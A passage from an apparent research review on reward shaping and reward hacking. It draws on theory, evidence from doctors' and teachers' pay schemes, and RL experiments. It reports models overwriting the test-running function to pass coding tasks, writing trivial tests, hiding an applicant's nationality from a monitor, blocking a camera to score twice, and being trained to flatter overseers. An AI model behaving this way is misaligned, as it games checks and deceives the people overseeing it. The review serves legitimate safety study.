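A correctly shaped reward ranks policies exactly as the outcome reward does. Designers often want a local reward to do more, such as catch a wrong argument behind a right answer. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove that nearly every reward that differs from the true one is unsafe to optimize when the set of policies is rich (see the first section).

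A policy's visit counts record how often, on average, it takes each action in each situation, with later visits discounted. Its expected reward is the sum of these counts multiplied by the rewards. A reward function is therefore a direction in the space of visit counts, much as $f$ and $g$ were directions in the space of effort. If two reward functions have different directions, and the policy can shift slightly in any direction, some small shift raises one reward and lowers the other. Potential-based shaping avoids this because the reward it adds has the same expected total under every policy.

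Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies if we consider only the set of all policies within some margin of the highest proxy reward, or only the set of all nearly deterministic policies. This is because both sets leave room for small policy changes in every direction.

A finite set of policies allows useful stand-ins as long as the visit counts don't all lie on one line. This mild condition comes from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which corrects the original theorem. Skalse and colleagues illustrate the finite case with a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms (an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen). The last column below adds the worst-case loss in value when the robot maximizes the proxy.

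| True value of each room | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | no | 1 of 3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | yes | 2 of 3 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | no | none |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes | none |

In the last row, the proxy gives more reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen alone, although the kitchen is worth more. The robot still does best by cleaning everything, so the error does no harm unless the robot lacks the time. In the first row, the proxy never gives a worse plan more reward than a better one, but the robot can leave the kitchen dirty without losing any proxy reward. An unhackable proxy can therefore leave more room for gaming than a hackable one.

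The first row also becomes hackable once the robot can act at random, as language models do. Cleaning only the bedroom, half the time, earns a proxy reward of 0.5 and has a true value of 0.5, while cleaning the bedroom 40 percent of the time and the kitchen every time earns a proxy reward of only 0.4 but has a true value of 1.4.

Step rewards can correct a flaw in the outcome reward only if adding them changes how policies are ranked. If the ranking changes and neither the outcome reward nor the new total is constant, the theorem implies that some change of policy raises the total while lowering the outcome reward. A penalty of 5 for stepping on the faulty switch would have this effect, and it would be an improvement. A local reward can reduce the room for gaming only by giving up the guarantee of potential-based shaping. Whether it reduces that room depends on how accurately it measures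 what the outcome reward misses.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their standard may be too strict, because it counts a pair as hackable even if the only conflict involves valuable behavior that the proxy fails to reward, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. Hackability also doesn't mean that training will produce hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing deliberately imperfect rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings.

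### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Under a less demanding standard, the proxy only has to be close to the true reward. If each reward is off by at most $c$, a policy's total over $T$ rewards is off by at most $cT$, and choosing the policy with the highest proxy total loses at most $2cT$ of true reward. With an error of up to 0.05 per reward, a single outcome reward can lose at most 0.1, while 40 step rewards could lose up to 4. The loss is that large only if the errors add up instead of canceling, but training tends to favor policies where they do add up. Setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode avoids the problem, because the errors then cancel however large they are.

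*Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the unhackable standard as too restrictive and proposes a definition meant to separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal. Under this definition, a reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the behavior of a reference policy, such as the model before training. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the reference policy.

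A proxy reward can correlate highly with the true reward and still allow severe gaming, as in Baker's model of pay. Suppose the reference model gives a good answer 49.5 percent of the time, a bad one 49.5 percent of the time, and one that exploits a grader bug 1 percent of the time. The true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 1, 0 and 2. The correlation is 0.92 because the exploit is rare. But the policy with the highest proxy reward always uses the exploit, so the average true reward falls from 0.495 to zero. The same could happen with a step score that agrees well with human judgment on ordinary solutions.

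Penalizing drift from the reference model can prevent this, but how well it works depends on the penalty. The usual one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows with the logarithm of how many times more often the model does something than the reference model does. In this example, the model gives at most 78 percent good answers under this penalty, whatever its strength. The chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself, so it penalizes making a rare behavior common far more heavily. With this penalty at its best strength, the model gives 96 percent good answers and uses the exploit about 4 percent of the time.

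## Evidence from people paid on many indicators

The proofs so far describe agents that fully maximize their reward. Studies of real pay schemes can measure how close people come to doing this. The largest scheme that splits pay among many indicators is the UK's Quality and Outcomes Framework, which began in April 2004. It paid family doctors' practices on 146 indicators, 76 of them clinical, and at first supplied 20 to 25 percent of their income.

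### How a practice earned its pay

Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2007) explain in *Doctor Behaviour Under a Pay for Performance Contract* that most clinical indicators measured the percentage of suitable patients who met a standard. The practice itself declared which patients with the disease were suitable. Pay rose linearly with the percentage between a lower and an upper threshold, then stayed flat. One indicator, worth 19 points, measured how many suitable heart patients had blood pressure of 150/90 or less, with thresholds of 25 and 70 percent. In the scheme's second year, a point was worth £124.60 to an average practice.

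Suppose 56 of a practice's 100 heart patients meet the standard. The practice earns 13.1 points, or about £1,630. It can earn the full £2,370 by bringing down the blood pressure of 14 more patients, or by declaring 20 of the other 44 unsuitable, since 56 is 70 percent of the remaining 80. Doctors could legitimately exclude patients for reasons such as terminal illness, a bad reaction to a drug or the patient's refusal. Without exclusions, the scheme would have rewarded doctors for pressing treatment on people who shouldn't have it.

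*Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* found no association between how much the Framework paid for an indicator and the health gain expected from it. The Framework therefore had many measures with poorly chosen weights, and in the economic models that combination can do harm.

### Rewarded and unrewarded care

In *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011) used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices to check whether practices neglected unrewarded activities. They followed 23 rewarded activities and 19 unrewarded ones. For each, they projected the 2000–1 to 2002–3 trend forward and compared it with what practices later recorded. The table gives the average differences in percentage points.

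| Type of care | First year of the scheme | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded measurement, such as blood pressure checks | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Rewarded prescribing | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Unrewarded measurement | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Unrewarded prescribing | −0.9 | −1.7 |

The first-year differences for unrewarded care were not statistically significant. By the third year, both kinds of unrewarded care were below trend, as effort substitution predicts, but the trend itself was rising. Among patients with high blood pressure, for example, the share with a blood sugar test on record rose from 25 percent in 2000–1 to 78 percent in 2006–7, whereas the earlier trend would have taken it to 91 percent.

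That trend may have been too optimistic. Six of the 23 rewarded activities also fell significantly below their projections, which a shift of effort toward rewarded work can't explain. Every practice joined the scheme at the same time, so there was no control group to show what would have happened without it.

Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality*, reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. The median rewarded indicator was 6.1 percentage points above trend after one year but 0.7 above after three. The median for unrewarded care was on trend after one year and 1.9 points below it after three. The figures for unrewarded care come from the 19 activities in the 2011 study, so they don't independently confirm that study's findings. Deaths from the targeted diseases fell no faster than expected from trends in similar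 countries.

Removing the rewards had a clearer effect. Three years after they ended, recorded care across 31 indicators was a median of 12.8 points below trend. Scotland dropped the scheme in 2016 while England kept it, which gave researchers the control group they had lacked. Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, found that Scottish practices did worse than English ones on 12 of 16 indicators after one year and on 10 after three years.

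Some of these swings probably come from changes in record-keeping. If a practice didn't record that a patient had met a blood pressure target, the target counted as missed under the Framework. Recorded quality could fall because staff stopped entering results, even if patients were just as healthy.

### Whether the doctors' tasks competed

Effort substitution requires that work on one task make work on another harder. Rodríguez-Lesmes and Vera-Hernández (2025) tested this in *Multitasking, Two-part Contracts, and Bunching* with data from about 8,000 English practices. In 2011, the scheme changed the terms of one group of indicators, mostly by cutting rewards or tightening requirements, and left 41 others unchanged. If the tasks were linked in this way, practices should have shifted effort to the unchanged indicators.

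The test compares practices below the upper threshold with practices at it, on each unchanged indicator. Those below still gain from extra effort, so they should respond when the work gets easier or harder. Those at the threshold should respond less, because their pay stops rising there. The method works only where practices visibly cluster at the threshold, which they did on 25 of the 41 indicators.

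Performance fell significantly on five of the 25 indicators, and there was no evidence of substitution on any of them. Two of the five falls are no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. Performance probably fell because one visit can serve several indicators. The 2011 changes removed the rewards for recording diabetic patients' blood sugar, blood pressure and cholesterol. A practice that calls these patients in less often has fewer chances to test their urine for early kidney damage, which still earned a reward.

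This doesn't contradict the 2011 study. For each unrewarded activity, Doran and colleagues excluded patients who had another disease for which that activity was rewarded, and those patients were the most likely to benefit from a shared visit. Rodríguez-Lesmes and Vera-Hernández compared rewarded tasks with one another, seven years into the scheme, after practices had hired more nurses. Together, the studies suggest that doing one rewarded task often helped with others, while some care outside the scheme fell modestly behind.

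### How much gaming there was

Gravelle and colleagues estimated how many patient exclusions were improper at 916 Scottish practices. Excluding another patient benefits a practice between the lower and upper thresholds, but not one already above the upper threshold. Practices that missed the upper threshold in the first year excluded 0.87 percentage points more patients in the second year than practices that had reached it. If gaming caused the whole difference, about 11 percent of exclusions were improper.

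The true figure could be lower, because a practice that has already earned full pay has little reason to record even legitimate exclusions. It could also be higher, because a practice with many unsuitable patients can reach the threshold by legitimately excluding them, which raises the exclusion rate in the group assumed to have no motive for gaming.

Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2012), in *Exempting dissenting patients from pay for performance schemes*, calculated how much 8,229 English practices gained from excluding patients in 2008–9. The median exclusion rate was 4.5 percent. Exclusions brought in 5.4 percent of the clinical points, worth £30.8 million in total or £3,834 for the average practice, and improper exclusions earned at most that much because the figures also include proper ones.

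Rodríguez-Lesmes and Vera-Hernández checked for another sign of gaming. If practices exclude patients to reach a threshold, exclusion rates should be higher just above it than just below. They found this pattern on only 3 of 40 indicators.

Practices could also adjust the number of patients they reported as having a disease. Reporting more raised the value of each point, which benefited practices above the upper threshold, while reporting fewer made the threshold easier to reach. Gravelle and colleagues found that practices above the thresholds in the first year reported more disease in the second, by about 4 percent of the expected level. This is weaker evidence of gaming, because well-run practices may both meet targets and find more cases. Ho and colleagues cite a more suspicious pattern, in which blood pressure readings that counted toward pay were systematically lower than readings at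 other times of year and sat at the payment target.

But practices also did a lot of unpaid work. In the second year, 90.8 percent were above the upper thresholds, and they could have treated 12.4 percent fewer patients without losing income. Gravelle and colleagues attribute this to altruism. Some of the extra work may have been a safety margin, since a practice can't be sure of its final ratio until the year ends. To the extent that the work was altruistic, the Framework is weak evidence of how an AI system that follows only its reward would behave.

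### Schemes with fewer measures

Under the Job Training Partnership Act, a US program of the 1980s and 1990s, local agencies earned awards for meeting a few numerical standards, such as the share of trainees who had jobs when they left. Agencies had some freedom to decide when a trainee officially left. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found that agencies used this freedom to report jobless trainees when it would reduce their awards least. They also concluded that the practice harmed the training. The gaming was possible because the threshold was yearly and the exit date was flexible, so the study can't show whether more standards would have reduced it.

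In 1996, Chicago's public school district began using standardized test scores to put schools on probation and hold pupils back. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, examined results from 1993 to 2000. They looked for classrooms where scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and where pupils shared improbable strings of answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year. In 2002, the district retested more than 100 classrooms. Scores fell sharply in the suspected classrooms but held up in classrooms that had made large gains without suspicious answers.

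Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, also found that Chicago teachers shifted effort away from science and social studies after the policy began, while reading and math scores rose sharply. Schools also placed more pupils in special education, which resembles the doctors' exclusions. Younger pupils made no gains on a separate low-stakes state test, so part of the improvement was specific to the rewarded test.

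Chicago's cheating rate is the share of classrooms where someone falsified answers, while the doctors' rate of improper exclusions is the share of patients whom a practice improperly left out of a calculation. Chicago's rate seems worse, but the gap can't be attributed to the number of measures, because the rates count different things and the stakes and chances of detection also differed.

### When pay covers only one of two tasks

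*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain, List and Tanaka, 2018) reports a more controlled test in Chinese factories. The researchers offered a bonus for quantity and also tracked quality, which did not affect the bonus, in more than 2,200 observations of 126 workers. Among workers on a flat base wage, output rose substantially and quality fell sharply. Among workers whose base pay already depended on output, the bonus raised output only a little and left quality unchanged.

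The second group already had a reason to favor quantity, so the bonus changed their incentives less. But base pay depended on the job, so other differences between the jobs may also have mattered. The experiment shows that rewarding one task can worsen performance on another. It had no bonus for quality, so it can't show whether paying for both would have prevented the damage.

Such damage is far from universal. Rodríguez-Lesmes and Vera-Hernández cite nine studies of the trade-off between quantity and quality, including the factory experiment, and note that most of the evidence shows no such trade-off. They also describe a study of US medical groups in which performance pay did little harm to unrewarded care. But it also did little for rewarded care, probably because the rewards were too small or too easy to overlook, so the study is only weak reassurance that effective incentives would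 leave unrewarded care unharmed.

The incentive did work at one business school. In the early 1990s, the Simon School at the University of Rochester changed how it evaluated and rewarded professors to encourage better teaching. Brickley and Zimmerman (2001) studied the results in *Changing Incentives in a Multitask Environment*. Thiele (2007) reports in *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* that teaching quality improved significantly and research output declined. The theory predicts this when two tasks compete for professors' time. However, this is a before-and-after comparison at one school, so other changes in those years could have contributed. The school also wasn't necessarily worse off, since it may have considered better teaching worth some lost research.

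### Weights that differ from the list

When managers set the weights by judgment, a measure can end up with little or no effect, much as if a formula had given it a weight of zero. Ittner, Larcker and Meyer (2003), in *Subjectivity and the Weighting of Performance Measures*, studied a large financial services firm that based its branch managers' bonuses on a balanced scorecard. Superiors decided how much each measure counted.

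They put most of the weight on financial results, changed their criteria from quarter to quarter and considered factors outside the scorecard. They also ignored some measures that predicted later financial performance and gave weight to others that didn't. Branch managers complained of favoritism and uncertainty, and the firm eventually replaced the scorecard with a bonus based only on revenue.

The firm had many measures on paper, but far fewer reliably affected pay, so a study that only counted the measures would have misclassified the scheme. The evidence comes from a single firm and concerns how superiors awarded bonuses more than how branch managers tried to earn them.

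### The missing comparison

None of these studies varies the number of indicators while keeping the money at stake the same. The Framework's designers chose a wide range of indicators partly to stop doctors from concentrating on too few activities. But every practice faced the same list, so nobody knows whether a list of 20 indicators would have led to more neglect or less gaming. A direct test would randomly assign practices to a short or a long list, with the same maximum bonus, and measure patients' health independently of the practices' records.

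*Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) came closer to such a test. It studied the 36 practices in the London borough of Tower Hamlets, which could leave the Framework without losing money and join a local scheme that promoted more holistic care. The 29 practices that left chose to do so, so they may have differed from the seven that stayed. The study also judged them on the Framework's own indicators, so it would miss any improvement in care that those indicators don't measure.

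In a randomized trial in India, Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2021, *Different Strokes for Different Folks?*) paid some maternity-care providers for following recommended practices and others for the health of mothers and babies. Both contracts reduced heavy bleeding after birth by similar amounts. Providers with advanced qualifications did better than those without when paid for health results, but the two groups did equally well when paid for following practices. The trial did not vary how finely each contract divided the pay.

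## Experiments that compare sparse and dense rewards on the same task

Researchers can make the comparison missing from the pay studies by training copies of one AI model on the same tasks and changing only the reward.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran the most direct comparison of sparse and dense rewards, in an appendix to *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. The grading had a known loophole that let the model pass without solving the problem, by writing its own version of `run_tests()`, the function that runs the tests. The sparse reward gave credit for correctness only if a program passed every test, while the dense reward gave credit in proportion to the number of tests passed.

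Cheating became dominant slightly later under the dense reward than under the sparse one, but the difference was not statistically significant, and cheating ended at about the same level under both. Models trained on the dense reward solved slightly more problems at the end. The pattern was similar whether or not the researchers added a monitor that penalized suspected cheating.

The similar end level makes sense because a program that replaces the tests gets full credit under either reward, and no honest program can get more. Splitting the credit among the tests did not fix the flaw, which was in the function that ran them all.

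### Why cheating spread more slowly

The models discovered the loophole at about the same time under both rewards, but cheating then took longer to become dominant under the dense reward. Wong and colleagues attribute this delay to the *advantage* of the early cheats, which determines how strongly GRPO reinforces them. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The first 50 cheats had a lower average advantage under the dense reward, probably because partial credit raised the average reward of the other attempts in their groups.

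An example with invented rewards shows how large the effect can be. In a group of 16 attempts, one cheats and earns 1, while the other 15 fail and earn 0. The cheating attempt's advantage is 3.87. If the honest attempts instead earn partial credit, with five at 0.2, five at 0.5 and five at 0.8, the cheating attempt still earns 1 but its advantage falls to 1.76.

Partial credit slows the spread of cheating only if honest attempts earn different amounts. A higher average alone would not produce this drop in the cheat's advantage. If all 15 honest attempts earned 0.5, the advantage would still be 3.87, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same proportion as the gap between the cheat's reward and the average. Differences among honest attempts also give training honest behavior to reinforce.

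Two of the dense-reward runs had a different problem, in which the model's answers suddenly grew until every one hit the length limit. Only one of these runs had the loophole. Wong and colleagues did not see this collapse with all-or-nothing rewards. They think that on some problems, partly correct answers received a more negative advantage than the overlong ones, so training favored length. GRPO also tends to penalize a long bad answer less than a short one, though they consider this a smaller factor.

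The overlong answers earned almost no reward, so this was a training failure rather than gaming. The paper's main measure counts collapsed runs together with runs that cheated, so it does not measure gaming alone.

Wong and colleagues say the experiment gave no clear result, and it covers only one small model and one loophole. A flaw in a single test could have had a different effect. Suppose one of ten tests accepts any program that prints "0". Printing "0" earns a tenth of the reward under pro-rata credit but nothing under an all-or-nothing reward, because the program still fails the other nine tests. Dense rewards therefore make small flaws worth exploiting, even when they don't change the value of a large one.

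### Lower performance is not proof of gaming

Most other comparisons measure only how often the trained model succeeds at the task. A dense reward can lower this success rate by encouraging gaming, but it can also lower it by disturbing training.

*ACE-SQL* (Chen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer questions by querying a database. The model first acted as a "retriever", picking the relevant columns, and then as a "generator", writing a query that used them. Both roles shared the same parameters. The generator earned a reward only if its query returned the right result.

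The researchers tried two rewards for the retriever. The sparse one required an exact match with the set of columns that had most often led to correct queries. The dense one was

$$\text{coverage} - 0.5 \times \text{noise}$$

Both measures use the sets of columns that have led to a correct query. Coverage is the highest share of any one set that the selection includes. Noise is the share of selected columns that appear in none of the sets.

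To measure the retriever alone, the researchers passed the columns it retrieved to a separate, fixed model that wrote the queries. The sparse reward raised the score in this test by 2.7 points, from 61.5 to 64.2 percent, while the dense reward raised it by only 0.8. The full pipeline's score rose from 63.6 to 65.3 percent with the sparse reward but fell to 62.1 percent with the dense one, a loss of 1.5 points, or about 23 of the 1,534 test questions.

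Chen and colleagues suggest that the dense reward may have led to reward hacking, with the model settling for selections that looked reasonable but were incomplete. A selection with three of four necessary columns earns 0.75, although the generator can't write a correct query without the fourth. But adding the fourth column would earn more, so a model that stops at three has not maximized the reward.

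The formula also lets a model earn full reward for a cluttered selection. If the model selects every column that appears in any successful set, its coverage is 1 and its noise is 0. The accuracy scores can't show whether the model did either of these things.

Another explanation, which doesn't involve gaming, is that learning to pick columns may have damaged the ability to write queries. The dense reward nearly always differs between attempts, so the retriever gets a learning signal even when every query fails and the generator gets none. Chen and colleagues measured the gradients, which determine how strongly each job changes the shared parameters. Under the dense reward, the retriever's gradient stayed about twice as large as the generator's for much of the middle and later training. The comparison also changed more than density, since the sparse reward had a single target and the dense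 one accepted overlap with any successful set.

### How the training method changes the comparison

The effect of density can also depend on how the training method assigns credit. Zhang and colleagues trained robot arms on long chores with several rewards, using both PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and their own variant of it. In PPO, a late failure can count against subtasks the robot had already completed correctly. Their variant weakens this effect. The table gives the percentage of chores completed.

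| Reward | PPO | Their variant |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chore only | 78.2 | 87.8 |
| Each finished subtask | 80.2 | 89.4 |
| Continuous progress | 81.8 | 89.0 |
| Continuous progress, faded out during training | not tested | 89.6 |

The densest reward did best under PPO. Under the variant, rewards for finished subtasks did slightly better than rewards for continuous progress, and fading out the progress reward did best. The differences under the variant are tiny. The benchmark normally has 500 trials, so 0.4 points would be two trials and 0.6 points three.

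The difference between the columns is much larger. With no change in the reward, the variant raised success by 9.6 points, while the densest reward raised it by 3.6 points under PPO. Dense rewards may therefore help partly by compensating for poor credit assignment, which a better training method can also fix. All these figures measure completed chores, so they can't show whether any robot gamed the progress estimates.

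### When success is too rare

The case for dense rewards is strongest where a model almost never succeeds. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, a sparse reward failed to teach FlowFree, a puzzle in which the player joins matching colored dots with paths that fill a grid. A dense reward raised success from 2.4 to 7.9 percent. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, dense rewards raised success from 2.9 to 6.1 percent. The dense reward wasn't needed on mazes, where it brought success to 72.2 percent, about the same as the sparse reward did.

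Success on FlowFree rose even though the reward looks easy to game, so the model learned more than how to earn the easy part of it. The reward gives a weight of 0.35 to leaving the original dots in place, 0.30 to connected regions of color, 0.20 to filling the grid and only 0.15 to valid paths between dots. A video that preserves the dots and solves nothing can earn more than a third of the maximum.

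Gaming appeared when the researchers removed the penalty for drifting from the original model. The model could then satisfy parts of the checker with implausible patterns while the video got worse. Restoring a modest penalty prevented this. The example can't show that the dense reward caused the gaming, because there was no matching sparse-reward run without the penalty.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, studied rare success more directly by changing a model's chance of success before reinforcement learning. They used one problem from AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. The task is to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy a certain equation. They first trained some copies of the model on the correct answer and trained others to avoid it. The sparse reward was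 1 for the right answer. For the dense reward, a second language model also gave credit for any of five key intermediate results, with more for later ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in 128 attempts.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the answer | 26.6 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| Unmodified | 3.9 | 10.2 | 92.2 |
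| Trained to avoid the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unmodified model improved a lot, but the setup was unusually favorable to dense rewards. The researchers trained and tested on the same problem, and they used a known solution to write the list of intermediate results. The dense reward, unlike the sparse one, therefore contained information about how to solve the problem. The result shows what a model can learn from an accurate dense reward, but it doesn't show how well a typical one works.

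The bottom row is closer to gaming. Under the dense reward, the model that had trained to avoid the answer raised its average reward to about 0.6 without ever getting the answer right. Clay and colleagues interpret this as partial learning, since the model recovered real steps of the solution. That is fair if the designer values those steps, but if only the answer matters, the reward rose with no gain in value. The rise in reward would look the same in both cases.

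In a simpler task, the model had to produce an exact movie quotation of 68 characters. One small model started with a success rate of about 0.5 percent. Sparse reward raised this to 10 percent, and a dense reward based on how closely the text matched the quotation raised it to nearly 50 percent. But when the same model had already learned the quotation in earlier training, dense reward did worse than sparse reward, with which the model produced the exact text 98.7 percent of the time. Clay and colleagues think the dense reward gave too little incentive to get the quotation exactly right. If each wrong character reduces the reward by an equal share, a version with one error still earns more than 98 percent of the full reward. Dense reward can therefore help a model early in training but hold back its progress when its answers are almost correct, which is a reason to fade out partial credit,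 as Zhang and colleagues did.

The benefit also varies between models. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, removed between two and eight paragraphs from long documents and trained models to put them back in order. A random order of eight paragraphs has a 1 in 40,320 chance of being completely correct, but on average it puts one paragraph in the right place and so earns partial credit.

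Xiao and colleagues then tested the models on other long-document tasks. LLaMA-3.1-8B did about equally well with partial credit and all-or-nothing reward, but Qwen2.5-7B did clearly better with partial credit. As a safeguard, an answer scored zero under partial credit if it repeated or left out a paragraph. Without this rule, a model could put the same paragraph in all eight positions and be sure of one correct placement.

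### The argument for supervising the process

All these experiments judge a model by its final result. Another argument for step rewards concerns how the model reaches that result. Supporters call rewarding the steps *process supervision*, as opposed to *outcome supervision*, which rewards only the result.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) make the case for process-based feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, an early comparison of the two methods. Designers can easily filter out wrong answers when they know the right ones. Right answers with faulty reasoning are much harder to catch, and they do harm when the reasoning is the product, as in teaching. A person also has to understand a step to approve it, so process-based feedback favors methods that people can follow. In the longer term, this might help reveal systems that reach attractive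 results by deceiving or manipulating people.

The researchers tested the argument on grade-school math problems with a 70-billion-parameter language model. Some versions learned only from final answers and five worked examples in the prompt. Others first learned to imitate human-written solutions, which the researchers counted as process supervision. Each system wrote 96 solutions per problem and picked one, either by majority vote or with a reward model that scored solutions. In the table, "flawed reasoning" is the percentage of correct answers whose solutions had at least one wrong step.

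| Training | How it picked a solution | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer reward | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final-answer reward | Reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions, then final-answer reward | Reward model | 14.2 | 3.7 |
| Human solutions, then step rewards | Reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The first two rows have similar rates of wrong answers but very different rates of flawed reasoning, so a designer who checked only the answers would have missed most of the difference. As in the chess example, whether the flawed reasoning counts as gaming depends on whether the designers wanted sound reasoning.

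In the last two rows, once the model had learned from human solutions, a final-answer reward led to no more flawed reasoning than step rewards did, which complicates the argument for step rewards. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the human solutions and from the reward model used to choose among the attempts. In the fourth row, that reward model had learned only from final answers, yet Uesato and colleagues found that its scores resembled human judgments of individual steps.

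The measurements were also noisy. For each system, raters checked 200 solutions with correct answers, and they often disagreed. The rates of flawed reasoning in the third and fifth rows were 2.1 and 0.5 percent if we count only errors that both raters found, and 22.8 and 7.1 percent if we count errors that either rater found. Step feedback had the lower rate by both counts, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

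### Rewarding each step on a forecast

Even with a reward for every step, a model can use an early step to make later rewards easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. It requires at least two steps that raise the total reward together but would not do so separately. Designers usually deal with gaming by changing the reward once they notice it, but a long plan is harder to recognize than a single bad action, especially if the early steps interfere with the checks on later ones.

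MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action with the rewards that come after it, but MONA does not. An overseer instead forecasts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, and this forecast becomes part of the reward for taking action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$:

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The model can still learn to make long-term plans, but only from the overseer's foresight, not from the rewards its actions later led to. Unlike potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, this method is meant to change it.

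The main experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on programming problems. The model first wrote tests and earned reward if they were valid and correct. It then wrote a program and earned reward according to those tests. The reward for the tests didn't depend on how well they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same expected output, and then passed them with a poor program.

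A hypothetical example shows why MONA removes the incentive to write trivial tests. Suppose a model writes tests and then a program. Any valid tests receive a reward of 1, and the program receives 1 if the tests are trivial but only 0.6 if they are demanding. Ordinary training credits the first step with both rewards, so trivial tests total 2 and demanding tests total 1.6. Under MONA, the second reward has no effect on the first step, and the overseer's approval is added instead. If that approval is 0.1 for trivial tests and 0.5 for demanding ones, trivial tests total 1.1 and demanding tests total 1.5.

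Across ten training runs with each method, ordinary training earned more of the measured reward than MONA, but its programs did badly on high-quality tests that the model had not seen. The models trained with MONA were much better at solving the problems.

In the other two experiments, MONA also prevented multi-step gaming that ordinary training produced. In one, the model first rewrote a loan application and then decided whether to accept it. Nationality affected how the simulated loans turned out, but a monitor penalized any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the rewritten text and use it in the decision. In the other, an agent on a simple grid pushed blocks into a hole in view of a camera. It was supposed to score with one block, but under ordinary training it learned to obstruct the camera and score twice.

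Both the ordinary training and the alternative gave rewards at each step, and they differed in whether later rewards could reinforce earlier actions. These experiments therefore don't show that dense rewards prevent gaming. The approval also has to be a real forecast. When Farquhar and colleagues let it depend on how the task turned out, multi-step gaming could return. Even noisy forecasts could work well.

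MONA sacrifices some performance. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, once played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see the point of such a move would not have approved it, and a system trained with MONA would not have learned it from winning games. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate. They recommended against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because they judged the risks from those systems too limited to justify the loss.

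MONA also leaves the model with an incentive to mislead its overseer at each step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the model has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards, but does have one to influence its current approval. If the overseer prefers answers that match their own beliefs, MONA will train the model to flatter them. Making each step longer reduces the number of judgments needed but makes each judgment harder.

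## Experiments with models that grade single reasoning steps

MONA requires an overseer to judge every step, and a large training run can produce millions of steps. Developers usually train a process reward model to judge them.

### How a step grader learns

Uesato and colleagues trained graders of this kind on grade-school math. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder problems and far more human feedback. A model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions with one step per line. People labeled the steps positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers then trained another GPT-4-based model to predict the labels. Its score for a whole solution is the probability that every step is correct, calculated by multiplying the step scores.

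For each of 500 test problems, a grader trained on step labels chose among 1,860 finished solutions, and its choice had the right answer 78.2 percent of the time. It beat both majority voting and a grader trained only on final answers. The two graders had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller graders trained on identical ones. The large step grader replaced human labelers in this comparison, and the small grader trained on step labels again did better.

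Lightman and colleagues call process supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. Their experiments can't show whether it reduces gaming, because they chose not to train any model on the grader's scores.

Human labels are expensive, so many later graders learn from automatic ones. In one common method, a model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if any completion reaches the right answer. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that such labels are often worse than human ones. The method probably accepts useless steps, such as one containing only the word "ready", because they leave the problem as solvable as before. According to *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), other developers take labels from a stronger model, or train graders to write out their reasoning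 before they judge a step.

### Choosing among answers and training on the scores

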